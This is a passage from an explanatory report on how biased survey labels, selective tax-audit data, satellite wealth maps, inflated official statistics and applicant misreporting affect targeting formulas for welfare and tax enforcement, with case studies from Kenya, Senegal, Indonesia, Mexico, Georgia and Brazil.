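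In *A very poor means test?* (2020), Gazeaud points out that most evaluations assume the consumption data are right, or at least that any errors are random. Even the poor results that Brown and colleagues found in nine African countries may therefore be too optimistic wherever a programme uses an absolute poverty line.

Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, used the same experiment to train one model on recall answers and another on diaries. Both models used gradient boosting, a flexible machine-learning method, and were applied to the same households. The first classed 53 percent of them as poor and the second 39 percent, yet their overall success rates, checked against diary data, were 70 and 72 percent. An official who saw only the success rates would have little reason to prefer either model.

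But the choice matters a good deal to the households. Recall misses more consumption in large families, where the respondent knows less about what everyone eats, so a model trained on recall makes large families look poorer than they are. Poor small families then lose out to them. With a fixed budget, classing too many households as poor also makes each payment smaller. Dietrich and colleagues weighted errors by how poor the affected households were. They found that an evaluation that ignored the faulty labels would miss roughly a third of the harm, or almost half when they took the closely supervised diaries as the truth.

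### Why a held-out test does not find the error

Dietrich and colleagues could see the problem only because some households had kept diaries. A government normally has one questionnaire and uses the answers both to fit its formula and to test it. Careful analysts set aside some of the households for testing. This shows whether the formula has memorized the other households' answers, but not whether the label is wrong, because the same mistake is in both groups.

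Let Y be a household's true log consumption and L the label in the survey. Suppose that households with traits x misreport by B(x) on average, so that

L = Y + B(x) + random error

A model that predicts L as well as possible learns the average label for each set of traits:

ŷ(x) = average of Y given x + B(x)

In the test data, L − ŷ(x) averages zero for every set of traits, so the model looks unbiased. But the error that matters is Y − ŷ(x), which averages −B(x). No test can detect this error without a separate measurement of Y. More data only allow the model to learn B(x) more exactly.

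For example, suppose families of eight consume 4,000 shillings a month per person but forget to mention a fifth of it in interviews. The survey records 3,200 and the formula predicts 3,200, so the prediction looks accurate even though it is 800 shillings too low. This problem, called circular validation, also limits the journalists' test of Kenya's formula. They held back a fifth of the households for testing, but those households came from the same survey they used to fit the formula. They could measure how far predictions were from what people had reported, but they could not check the reports.

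### Satellite maps that look like measurements

Statistical offices that have lost funding told the UN task force that they are considering wider use of alternative data over the next five to ten years. Satellite images are an obvious candidate because they cover places that no enumerator has visited. A neural network learns how the DHS wealth index varies with features visible in the images, such as lights at night, and then predicts the index everywhere else. Like a regression, the network is an optimizer that only makes predictions, and the people in the images do not cause its errors.

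A wealth map made from new satellite images may rely on old survey labels. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) describes a map for 2025 whose training data include 42,993 groups of surveyed households in 34 African countries. The latest labels are from 2011 for Angola, 2013 for Namibia and 2014 for Chad. The model can also learn from newer labels in other countries, but the data include no recent evidence of whether it still works in these three.

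A high R-squared can also make such a map seem more precise than it is. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 70,000 African neighbourhoods and explained 75 percent of the variation in wealth, which is close to the best result in the field. They then calculated the range around each prediction needed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. On an index from 0 to 100, the median range was 28.7 points wide. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1, where homes have basic floors and few durable goods, to 46.8, where they have televisions and refrigerators.

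With a poverty line at 20 points, trusting the predictions misclassified 20 percent of the poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13 percent of the others as poor. Using the model's uncertainty ranges kept both error rates under 5 percent but classified fewer than half of the neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues propose surveying the rest. The calibration that guarantees the ranges also needs survey data. It sets aside neighbourhoods with known wealth, measures how far the ranges miss, and widens all ranges accordingly, which works only if those neighbourhoods resemble the ones on the new map.

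Satellite predictions of wealth cluster around the average for the same reason that the predictions of a proxy means test do. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock found that the predictions underestimated wealth in cities and overestimated it in the countryside in all ten countries they studied. Much of the maps' accuracy also seems to come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, but from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone. The national figure therefore overstates how accurate the maps would be for a programme aimed at the urban poor.

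All this would matter less if everyone treated the maps as rough estimates. Aiken and colleagues worry that policymakers will take them for "objective" measures, and they list cases where satellite maps have already helped to direct aid (in Togo and Malawi, among others) or to evaluate programmes. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, show what goes wrong in an evaluation. If predicted wealth is

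Ŷ = kY + m + random error, with k below 1

then the difference between places with and without a programme shrinks by the factor k as well. With a k of 0.7, a road project that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to have raised it by 7, and a government might cancel a project that worked.

They suggest estimating k and m from labelled places set aside during training, then using (Ŷ − m)/k instead of the raw prediction. The correction is attractive because it needs no new survey, but it assumes that k is the same in the places under study as in the old data. It also can't recover a benefit that the images don't show. For example, if families spend a cash transfer on food, their roofs look the same from above.

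### Figures that officials have a reason to inflate

The errors described so far were accidental, but governments can gain from changing the figures they produce themselves from school registers, clinic records and national accounts.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official figures with independent household surveys across African countries. From 2000 the vaccine alliance GAVI paid poor countries for each additional child they reported giving three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but it did not pay for measles vaccinations. Sandefur and Glassman used measles as a comparison to see how the gap between official figures and surveys changed once the payments began. They estimate that the payments led governments to overstate coverage with the rewarded vaccine by about 5 percent.

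In their second case, the government itself was misled. When countries replaced primary school fees with a grant to schools for each pupil, schools gained a reason to report more pupils. Official enrolment figures then diverged from those in household surveys. After Kenya abolished fees in 2003, the official figures rose steeply while the surveys showed little improvement.

Some of these gaps may have innocent causes. Parents misremember vaccinations, a child can be enrolled without attending, and an official coverage rate is wrong if the population figure behind it comes from an old census. The measles comparison deals with much of this for vaccines, since an outdated population figure distorts both rates. The school case is weaker, because abolishing fees changed real enrolment as well as the incentive to exaggerate it. Both discrepancies came to light because somebody outside the reporting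 chain, often the DHS, had asked the households. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries should own and lead the successor to the DHS, partly because the old programme was expensive and an American company controlled access to the data. That would protect the surveys from another decision in Washington, but it would also put governments in charge of the check on their own figures.

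*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares reported economic growth with satellite records of night-time light, which governments cannot edit. Countries usually become brighter at night as their economies grow. Across 184 countries, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

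Martínez found that differences in economic structure, urbanization and electrification, such as autocracies having more mining or less electric lighting for the same output, did not explain the result. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, and it appeared only in parts of GDP that depend on government information and that outsiders can't easily verify. These findings make manipulation the more likely explanation on average, but they don't show which governments manipulated their figures, because light follows growth too loosely to judge a single country in a single year.

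Inflated growth figures can distort poverty estimates even when nobody manipulated the household survey. The World Bank team that ran the prediction competition advises analysts to check their models against GDP and labour market trends when no recent survey exists. Suppose an analyst instead updates a ten-year-old consumption survey using official growth of 2.7 percent a year when the true rate was 2 percent. Estimated average consumption would be about 7 percent too high, and many families just under the poverty line would be wrongly counted as above it.

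## Tax audits and property values in Senegal

A household survey includes families whom nobody suspected, but a tax office usually has labels only for the firms its inspectors chose to audit. A model trained on these selective labels learns where inspectors looked and what they found there. Two large field experiments in Senegal help show how much this matters. In one, inspectors were better than a formula at choosing which firms to audit, but in the other, where researchers had paid for good labels, a formula was much better than field staff at valuing houses.

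### Labels from the firms that inspectors visited

Suppose a city has 1,000 importers and 1,000 private clinics. Its tax inspectors know the port well and have audited 200 importers, finding an average of 4 million francs of evasion per audit. They have never audited a clinic, so they have no record that each one evades 9 million francs.

These 200 audits include no clinics, so a model trained on them scores a clinic like an importer with the same turnover and staff. Because clinics declare less turnover, the model might predict only 3 million francs of evasion for a clinic. If the analyst instead enters zero evasion for every unaudited firm, the model learns to predict no evasion by clinics. Either way, importers fill the top of the list, inspectors return to the port, and next year's training data come from importers again. The 200 audits found 800 million francs, while auditing 200 clinics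 would have found 1.8 billion. Testing the model on 40 held-back audits would not reveal the problem, because those firms are importers too.

The labels also mislead within the audited sector. Inspectors follow up tips and notice full warehouses, so the importers they pick evade more than others whose declarations look the same. Say the other 800 hide 1.5 million each. The average importer then hides 2 million, and the model predicts 4. It estimates

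E[evasion | traits, audited]

when the office needs

E[evasion | traits]

The two are equal only if, among firms with the same traits, the choice of which to audit is unrelated to how much they evade.

Auditing some firms at random would solve the selection problem, but it would mean inspecting firms that nobody suspects. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) treats audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service as a repeated choice between raising revenue and learning how much the whole population evades. Even a random audit records only the evasion that the inspector finds and chooses to write down.

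### Paper firms in Delhi

Under a value-added tax (VAT), a firm charges tax on its sales and deducts the tax its suppliers charged. A bogus firm has no business of its own and sells invoices that let its customers deduct tax on purchases they never made. Both sides can game a record-matching rule by reporting the same fictitious sale, so that their returns pass the check while the tax goes unpaid.

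In *Who Is Bogus?* (2018), Mittal, Reich and Mahajan trained a model on VAT returns from Delhi to find bogus firms. Their labels were what researchers call one-sided. The tax department could name bogus firms it had caught, but it had no list of firms known to be honest, since any other firm might have escaped notice.

An analyst who treats every uncaught firm as honest gets a model of

P(caught | traits) = P(bogus | traits) × P(caught | bogus, traits)

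If inspectors catch the same share of bogus firms everywhere, the predictions are too low but the ranking is right. If the share varies, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wholesalers are bogus and inspectors have caught half of them, while 200 of 1,000 service firms are bogus and inspectors have caught a tenth. The model gives wholesalers a 5 percent risk when the true rate is 10 percent, and service firms a 2 percent risk when the true rate is 20 percent.

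One-sided labels also make a model's errors hard to count. If the model flags a firm that inspectors never caught, the standard calculation counts it as a false alarm, even though the firm may be one the department is looking for. Someone has to visit the firm's address to find out whether the model was right.

### A risk score built without labels

Senegal fails to collect an estimated 23 percent of the VAT and close to 63 percent of the income taxes it is due. Until 2018, tax inspectors selected all the audits themselves, following rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit. The tax administration then let a team of economists use a risk score to choose about half of each year's audits in the participating offices. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the score.

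They merged each firm's tax declarations with customs records, state procurement payments and, in later years, reports from trading partners. They used these records to build two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and somebody else's records, for instance when a builder declares sales of 60 million francs but the state alone paid it 90 million. An anomaly is a figure out of line with similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. The final version used four discrepancies and six anomalies.

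A discrepancy earned one to ten points depending on its size, and an anomaly earned one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its peer group. The total for firm i was

Sᵢ = Σₜ aₜ Σₖ wₖ vᵢₖₜ

where vᵢₖₜ is the points for indicator k in year t, wₖ is the indicator's weight, and aₜ gives slightly more weight to recent years among the last four. If the builder's discrepancy earns ten points and its thin margin one, invented weights of 2 and 1 give it 21 points for the year.

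The team set the weights by judgement. Discrepancies counted for more than anomalies because an anomaly may only mean that a firm is badly run or having a poor year. Unlike a proxy means test, the formula was not fitted to data and used no optimizer. The team wanted something inspectors could understand, and it had few digitized audit results to train on. In an early trial, a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, predicted past evasion about as accurately as the hand-made indicators. But the data on past evasion came from firms that inspectors had chosen to audit, so the trial did not show how well either method would predict evasion by other firms.

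The score also ranked firms by how irregular their papers looked, whereas the treasury wanted to recover as much tax as possible from each audit. It treated low declared turnover as a warning sign, while inspectors picked firms that declared about 53 percent more turnover on average than the firms it picked. Even with better labels, a tax authority must still choose what to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black and Elzayn, 2022) used results from random audits in the United States and found that more flexible classifiers moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. A classifier predicts whether someone evades tax, and a middle-income taxpayer can be more likely to evade while owing much less.

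### Inspectors against the score

*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018) lists 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from a desk, in the plan registered for the first year. Inspectors submitted their choices before they knew the scores. The researchers then took about as many firms from the top of the score ranking in each tax office and added 202 short audits at random. Only 16 of the full audits and 33 of the short ones were on both the inspectors' list and the score-based list.

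The experiment therefore compares the cases that each method selected, rather than similar firms assigned by lottery. Inspectors could see which cases came from "new methods", but not whether the score or the lottery had selected them.

Audits chosen by score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors and detected 47 percent less evasion, as Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. The score-based audits were also less cost-effective.

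The size of the difference has changed a lot between versions. The 2022 paper, which used partial data, found no significant difference in the amounts that inspectors demanded from firms. In 2024 Brockmeyer still reported similar amounts for both methods, and said score-based audits were faster and needed fewer staff. An earlier version of the current paper, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, gave 18 points and 89 percent. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who check research for the World Bank, reproduced every exhibit in the main part of the latest version. Their check confirms that the data and code produce the published figures, but it can't show which way of measuring evasion is best. Every version found that inspectors carried out fewer of the cases the score selected, so that finding is safer to rely on.

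Some of the score's poor yield could come from inspectors not starting the audits it selected. Inspectors preferred large firms, but in the 2022 data they were less likely to start audits chosen by the score at almost every firm size. The registered plan counts the inspector's bonus among an audit's financial results, which suggests that inspectors earned more from audits that brought in more money. But reluctance can't fully explain the poor yield, because among the audits that inspectors did start, those chosen by the score were still five percentage points less likely to end in a demand for payment.

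The researchers also gave inspectors extra information on a random subset of the short audits. Some files came with the three main warning signs, and others also had the firm's data laid out in a spreadsheet. In the 2022 results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start a case but did not significantly increase the amount they recovered, so lack of time to assemble the data was evidently not what limited recoveries.

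Brockmeyer and colleagues found that the score did not reduce corruption either. Choosing firms by formula stops an inspector from sparing a friend or picking a victim, but he still meets the firm and writes the report, and a bribe can change what he writes. Local officials who falsify eligibility scores and customs officers who steer inspections take advantage of similar opportunities. The researchers planned to measure corruption by asking firms about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. A firm that paid to reduce its bill has a reason to say nothing, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

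The team also simulated what a machine-learning model would have achieved. The model was again a random forest, according to the replication guide of Bachas and colleagues (2025). Brockmeyer and colleagues write that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. But the researchers observed evasion only in audited firms. If nobody had audited any clinics, for example, a simulation on these records could not show whether a model would have found evasion among them.

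### Houses in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax of 8.6 percent of the rent their property earns or could earn, with a reduction for those who live in it. Between 2021 and 2023, during the capital's first digital property census, Knebelmann and colleagues randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to one of two valuation methods. In 47, field staff used their own judgement to estimate the rent, after asking the occupants where possible. In the other 47, staff entered eighteen features visible from the street, and a formula calculated the value, which the staff did not see.

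The formula was an elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks weights the data do not support well:

ln(value) = a + b ln(built area) + c (floors) + Σₖ θₖxₖ + neighbourhood effect

Built area came from satellite images, and the xₖ are features such as the garage, the fence and the type of cladding. The researchers fitted the weights to 4,916 valuations by certified assessors, about one for every seventeen properties in the wider study area. They also fitted a shorter formula without the xₖ and applied it to the same neighbourhoods.

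They then compared all three methods with the assessors' valuations of properties in the 94 neighbourhoods. The formula that used the staff's entries reduced the average valuation gap by 45 percent compared with the staff's own judgement. The shorter formula reduced it by 56 percent.

| Method | Average gap from assessors' value, in millions of francs | Median tax rate, cheapest fifth | Median tax rate, most expensive fifth |
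|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's judgement | about 8.5 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with staff's entries | 4.7 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula without them | 3.7 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Rates set by law | – | 4.4% | 8.6% |

When staff used their own judgement, owners of the most expensive properties paid less than half the tax rate that owners of the cheapest paid. The bill also depended heavily on which member of staff visited. Differences between individual members of staff explained 34 percent of the variation in the gap, compared with 9 percent when they only entered the property's features. Staff also valued the same photographed property about 31 percent lower when researchers said the owner was retired.

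The shorter formula performed best because of the staff's inaccurate entries, even though it had fitted the assessors' data slightly worse than the longer one, with an R-squared of 0.86 against 0.90. Trained assessors had recorded the features in the calibration data, so the regression estimated how much a type of cladding is worth when an expert identifies it. In the census, temporary staff had to choose among six types of cladding, and mistakes on this question caused more error than those on any other. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that with the assessors' entries, the longer formula's average gap would have been 1.9 million francs smaller, making it the best of the three. A test on carefully collected data doesn't show how accurate a formula will be when other people record the data.

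The tested version of the shorter formula still needed assessors to count floors, so it couldn't run on remote data alone. Better satellite images could provide the floor count, and the main results held when the researchers left building height out. The formula's inputs are hard to game, because an owner can't move a house to a cheaper neighbourhood and demolishing a storey would seldom save enough tax to be worthwhile.

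The researchers used the assessors' valuations both to fit the formulas and to judge them, which again risks circular validation. The results barely changed on properties that the researchers had not used for fitting, though this check can't reveal a bias that all assessors share. Rents offer some independent evidence, because for fully rented properties the values in the census had a correlation of 0.74 with the assessors' figures. Formulas fitted to owners' and tenants' own reports also came closer to the assessors' values than the staff did, although for these formulas only the difference in the median gap was statistically significant.

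Field staff still had an advantage with cheap properties. In the cheapest fifth, their median valuation was 83 percent of the assessors' figure, while both formulas overvalued by nearly a quarter. The formulas pull estimates toward the average, which is also why a proxy means test overestimates how well off poor households are. Staff did better when they had met the owner or the property was rented, presumably because they could see inside or ask about the rent. The formulas had smaller errors overall even here, but the staff's errors were less likely to lead to an excessive bill. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overcharging could use staff for the cheapest fifth and the shorter formula elsewhere. The government would first have to predict which properties are cheap, and the researchers' own prediction missed 17 percent of them.

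### Why the formula won on houses and lost on firms

The same tax administration ran both experiments. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that only the property formula was trained on ground truth, and that tax inspectors are highly skilled. Brockmeyer and colleagues attribute their result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

The random forest, which was trained on audit results, did only moderately better than the hand-weighted score. It should have done much better if missing ground truth were the main reason. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the forest learned from audits that people had chosen. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2025) also trained a model on such audits, in Italy. It estimates that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with the model's choices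 would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent, so a model can help even when its labels are selective. But the Italian proposal keeps nine out of ten of the officials' choices, whereas Senegal let an algorithm choose half the audits in its programme.

Pakistan's government assigned audits completely at random in some years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use data from those years to train models that choose whom to audit, so their labels don't reflect inspectors' habits. A field trial comparing such a model with experienced inspectors would test the ground-truth explanation much better than anything done in Senegal.

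The evidence for skill is stronger. The property census was carried out by 268 temporary workers, most of them new to the administration, who had four days of training. The researchers removed the least accurate staff from the data one at a time. Once they had removed 39 percent, the judgement of the rest was no longer significantly worse than the formula that used staff entries. This doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate, because differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample. But staff with at least three years of higher education were 23 points more likely to be in the better group, as one would expect if knowledge matters. The skill was hard to teach quickly, since a fact sheet on property values made no difference and staff did not improve with practice.

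Skill at choosing cases is harder to isolate among tax inspectors, because they also produced the results used to judge their choices. Inspectors who work harder on the cases they picked will find more evasion in them, even if they chose no better than the score did. In Dakar, by contrast, the people who supplied the benchmark had no part in the census valuations. The inspectors seem unlikely to have been openly hostile to the score, since 80 percent told the researchers that they favoured data-driven selection, but they may still have started with the files they knew.

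Location and built area account for most of the variation in Dakar's property values, and satellites can measure the area. Evasion is harder to measure because firms try to hide it, and only about 28 percent of Senegalese taxpayers appeared in third-party records. In the 2022 results, audits chosen by the score were more likely than those chosen by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with third-party data, but less likely at firms without it. This comparison within one experiment is the best support for the view that the score failed partly because it lacked data. Matching more third-party records to taxpayers may not help indefinitely, because firms adapt. Bachas and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms facing new third-party records moved their evasion to entries that were harder to check.

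Matching complex cases with skilled staff also matters. In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from managers or from an algorithm. Automatic assignment reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm only chose who handled each case, so it didn't have to predict which firms were evading or learn from selective labels. Managers still outperformed it, which makes it harder to attribute the Senegalese result to labels alone.

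## How applicants respond to scored questions

A family applying for a cash transfer can game the system more easily than the owner of a house in Dakar, because officials ask about possessions that are small enough to hide. In these cases the applicants do the gaming, and the systems they face are regressions with fixed weights or simple income rules.

### Lying, giving things up and splitting the household

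The easiest response is to give a false answer. A family that denies having a television still keeps it, so it gives up almost nothing unless somebody checks. If a programme has a fixed number of places, that family may take the place of an honest family with the same television. Officials can catch the lie by visiting the home or by comparing answers with records that don't depend on what people say.

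A family can also actually sell its television, decide against buying a cow or leave a registered job. A home visit then finds nothing hidden. Researchers can detect this response only across whole populations, for instance by comparing sales of an asset in places where it affects the score with sales in places where it doesn't. Of the possible responses, this one harms the family most, and the harm can last if the family goes without a cow or a proper toilet. England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and owners boarded them up.

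Applicants can also misreport who lives with whom, even if everyone on the forms exists and the incomes they state may be true. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010), a study mainly of changes made by officials, mentions stories of families in Colombia "borrowing and lending children". Where a programme pays per household, a family can multiply its benefit by claiming to be several households. To notice, an official has to visit the home or find the same address on several forms.

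### Televisions in Indonesia

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, separated lies from real changes in what households owned across Indonesia. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households, about 40 percent of the population, to decide who would receive cash transfers and other benefits. The researchers worked with the government to add two questions that varied at random among the 34 provinces. In half the provinces enumerators asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the others about the number of rooms. A second random draw decided whether they asked about active SIM cards or a modern toilet. Families had reason to expect a new question to be asked again, since the government had repeated 26 of the 29 asset questions from its previous round.

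About six months later, the national statistics agency asked all four questions in a separate survey of some 290,000 households, which had no bearing on benefits. Even so, reported ownership of flat-screen televisions was 1.7 percentage points, or about 15 percent, lower in provinces where the targeting interview had included a question about them. Answers about rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change.

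The researchers then obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85 to 90 percent of the market. If families had really owned that many fewer televisions after six months, sales would have had to fall by 61 percent. Sales did not fall, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than about 4 percent. They estimated that at least 96 percent of the decline was in what people reported rather than what they owned. Phone companies' records showed no clear drop in SIM cards either, though that estimate is much less precise.

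Families did not know the formula, but they seem to have guessed which item mattered most. Banerjee and colleagues built an approximate version, in which denying ownership of a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier than a room or a toilet to hide from enumerators, who usually walk through the house.

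People lied in a survey with no benefits at stake, which matters because analysts fit proxy means tests to such surveys. If better-off families hide their televisions in these surveys, the households recorded as having no television will be richer on average than those that truly have none, and the regression will give televisions too little weight. In this case, the difference had shrunk by March 2017 to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

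The experiment is good evidence that one new question does not quickly stop people buying televisions, but much weaker evidence about the long run. The sales data end in December 2016, and the government first used the new beneficiary lists in early 2017, so nobody had yet seen a neighbour lose a transfer over a television. That could not happen later either, because the final formula left out the added questions. If a formula penalized televisions for ten years, people might learn to avoid them. The targeting questionnaire also covered 34 assets and housing traits, and the government kept the weights secret. The researchers expect more distortion from simple, well-known rules, such as the charity GiveDirectly's early practice of paying households with thatched roofs.

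Nor did the experiment measure lying in the targeting interview itself, where the stakes were real.

### Hidden cars and invented toilets in Mexico

Applicants to Mexico's cash-transfer programme Oportunidades described their own possessions, and officials then visited them at home, so researchers could compare the applicants' answers with what the officials found. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, found that many people left out goods they owned, while others claimed goods they did not have. The economist Blattman reproduces figures for individual items in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*.

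| Item | Owners who denied having it | Item | Non-owners who claimed to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Tap water | 32% |
| Phone | 73% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Concrete floor | 25% |

The left-hand figures are shares of owners, and few families this poor are likely to have a car. The figures also cover only recipients. If the programme was less likely to accept applicants who admitted to having a car, lying was less common among all applicants than among recipients.

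Some applicants claimed toilets they didn't have, which is harder to explain as gaming because a toilet makes a family look richer and less likely to qualify. Martinelli and Parker attribute these claims to embarrassment. They estimate that people hid more and exaggerated less when the possible benefit was larger, which is consistent with weighing money against shame. An inspector who looks only for hidden goods will miss these false claims, which can exclude the families the programme is meant to help.

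### Second interviews in Georgia

Families in Georgia can also try to lower their score by asking for another interview. The country's Targeted Social Assistance programme has used a proxy means test since 2015 and pays less as the score rises, with a particularly large drop at 65,000 points. The agency interviews a family again when, for example, a child is born or a new wage appears in government records. A family that thinks its score is wrong can request a new interview after a year.

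McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared each household's first score with its last. The first scores are distributed smoothly around the eligibility threshold of 65,000, but the last scores cluster just below it and are sparser just above. About 10 percent of households just below the threshold had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30 percent just above it. The share of households with interviews initiated by the agency did not jump at the threshold.

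The paper counts the request for a second measurement as manipulation in itself, which seems too broad. Every score contains some error, and a family just above the threshold has more to gain from correcting an honest mistake than a family just below it. People therefore ask for a second measurement mainly when the first went against them, which can create a pile-up just below the threshold even if nobody lies. Suppose 1,000 families score just above the threshold and 1,000 just below, and 300 of the first group and 100 of the second ask to be measured again. That leaves 700 families just above and 900 just below. If the new scores scatter widely on both sides, they add about the same number to each group, so the gap remains.

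The agency suspends payments for at least a year when it catches a family cheating. The probability of such a sanction did not jump at 65,000, so there is no sign that the extra requests were unusually dishonest, though the agency may miss most lies. Families who asked because of the threshold were also poorer than others with similar scores, and were about 20 percent less likely to be in the top third by earnings.

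McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that men in these families went on to work and earn more in formal jobs, rather than giving up work to protect the benefit. Evidence from other countries is more mixed. Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which targeted transfers affected whether people took formal or informal jobs, but did not greatly reduce total work.

### One-person families in Brazil

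Brazil's Cadastro Único, the registry that supplies the cash programme Bolsa Família and dozens of others, uses declared income rather than predicted income. Families declare their income and their members, and a rule divides the income by the number of members. In 2023 the income limit for Bolsa Família was 218 reais a month per person.

From late 2021 until early 2023 the programme was called Auxílio Brasil and introduced a minimum payment per family, whatever its size. The minimum reached 600 reais in August 2022. The federal audit court, TCU, pointed out that three adults could therefore collect 1,800 reais instead of 600 by registering as three families. Splitting a family can also qualify people who would otherwise be ineligible. For example, if a mother earns 1,000 reais and lives with two adult children who earn nothing, the family's income is 333 reais per person, which is over the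 2023 limit. If each child registers as a separate family, each has an income of zero, and they receive 1,200 reais between them.

Between October 2021 and October 2022, the number of one-person families in the registry rose by 62.1 percent and the number of larger families by 14.3 percent, according to federal comptroller figures quoted by TCU. *The Single Registry* (Bartholo 2024), written by the official in charge of the registry, reports that one-person families went from 15 percent of families receiving the benefit in 2021 to 27 percent in December 2022. Household statistics showed no similar jump in poor Brazilians living alone, according to December 2022 press coverage collected by the Brazilian research institute FGV, but the figure it gives, 7.7 percent, is for 2021, before most of the rise. Some of the new registrations were probably genuine, since 600 reais gives people who really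 live alone a good reason to sign up.

TCU's auditors drew a random sample of 4,000 families that had received the benefit in December 2022. Municipal workers tried to visit them between June and August 2023 and sent in records for 3,672. The visitors found that 33.4 percent had a different household from the one they had declared, and 17.9 percent had left out a member with an income. Declared income was wrong for 40.3 percent. The auditors concluded that 22.5 percent of families appeared ineligible, which is about 4.7 million families nationwide.

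When the auditors instead matched the registry against payroll and pension records, they found income discrepancies for only 8.3 percent of families. The matching covered everyone in the registry, whereas the visits covered only beneficiaries. But matching also misses informal earnings and undeclared husbands, because neither appears in any database.

The visits had weaknesses too. A third of them failed or only partly succeeded, and some information came from neighbours. They took place at least six months after the payment that put a family in the sample, long enough for someone to find work or move out. Bartholo argues that most wrongly included families live on the edge of poverty and are not committing fraud. She has an interest in defending the registry, but the audit does not contradict her, because it recorded whether an entry was wrong, not whether anyone meant to deceive.

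Brazil's government spent an extra 199.5 million reais to check household composition from March to December 2023, and the one-person share of beneficiaries fell from 27 to 19 percent. In August 2023 it stopped admitting new one-person families in any municipality where they already made up 16 percent of beneficiaries. BC Notícias reported that the government chose this limit because one-resident homes were 15.9 percent of the total in official statistics.

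The cap can be enforced without inspectors, but it makes an applicant's chance of getting the benefit depend on how many other people in town have registered alone. TCU praised the measure but warned that it could exclude people with a genuine claim. Brasil de Fato's *Quase 1 milhão de famílias de apenas uma pessoa foram cortadas* (2025) reports that the registry listed 6.1 million one-person families in February 2025, and that 3.9 million of them received Bolsa Família. Some of the other 2.2 million may have met the income rule and been excluded by the cap, but nobody has published a count.

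A home interview is fairer to people who live alone, if municipalities can carry it out. A law of December 2024 made the interview compulsory for one-person families, and in February 2025 the ministry began blocking new applicants who hadn't had one. A court settlement in July 2026 lets applicants get the benefit without the interview until July 2027, according to O Popular's *Governo muda regra do BPC e do Bolsa Família para famílias unipessoais*.

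### Gaming beside prediction error

A rough comparison using the Indonesian figures suggests that hidden televisions add little to the number of households wrongly included. If 1.7 percent of households hide a television and each gains 12 percentage points in its chance of qualifying, about 0.2 percent of all households qualify because of the lie. A formula with an R-squared of 0.46 that selects the lowest-scoring fifth wrongly includes about 9 percent of all households even when everyone answers honestly. But this estimate covers only one question, in a survey where the answers had no consequences for respondents, and the Mexican applicants who denied owning cars could also deny owning phones.

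Even large-scale gaming in Brazil did not produce a higher rate of inclusion errors than an ordinary formula produces with honest answers. Misreporting was widespread there, and 22.5 percent of recipients appeared ineligible. The basic proxy means test had an average inclusion error rate of 37 percent in Brown and colleagues' African surveys, where respondents weren't applying for anything. The comparison somewhat favours Brazil, because inclusion errors are easier to avoid in a programme that reaches 21 million families than in one that must pick out a small group. The audit also sampled only recipients, so it can't show how many poor families the registry missed.

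An applicant's false answer and the model's own error can also cancel out. If the elderly couple in Murang'a had left the radio off their form, Kenya's formula would have charged them something closer to what they could afford, though they should not have to lie to get a fair bill. A false answer can make a family's score more accurate if the model overestimates their means, but the same answer from a comfortable family makes the score less accurate. The number of false answers therefore overstates the damage they do to targeting.

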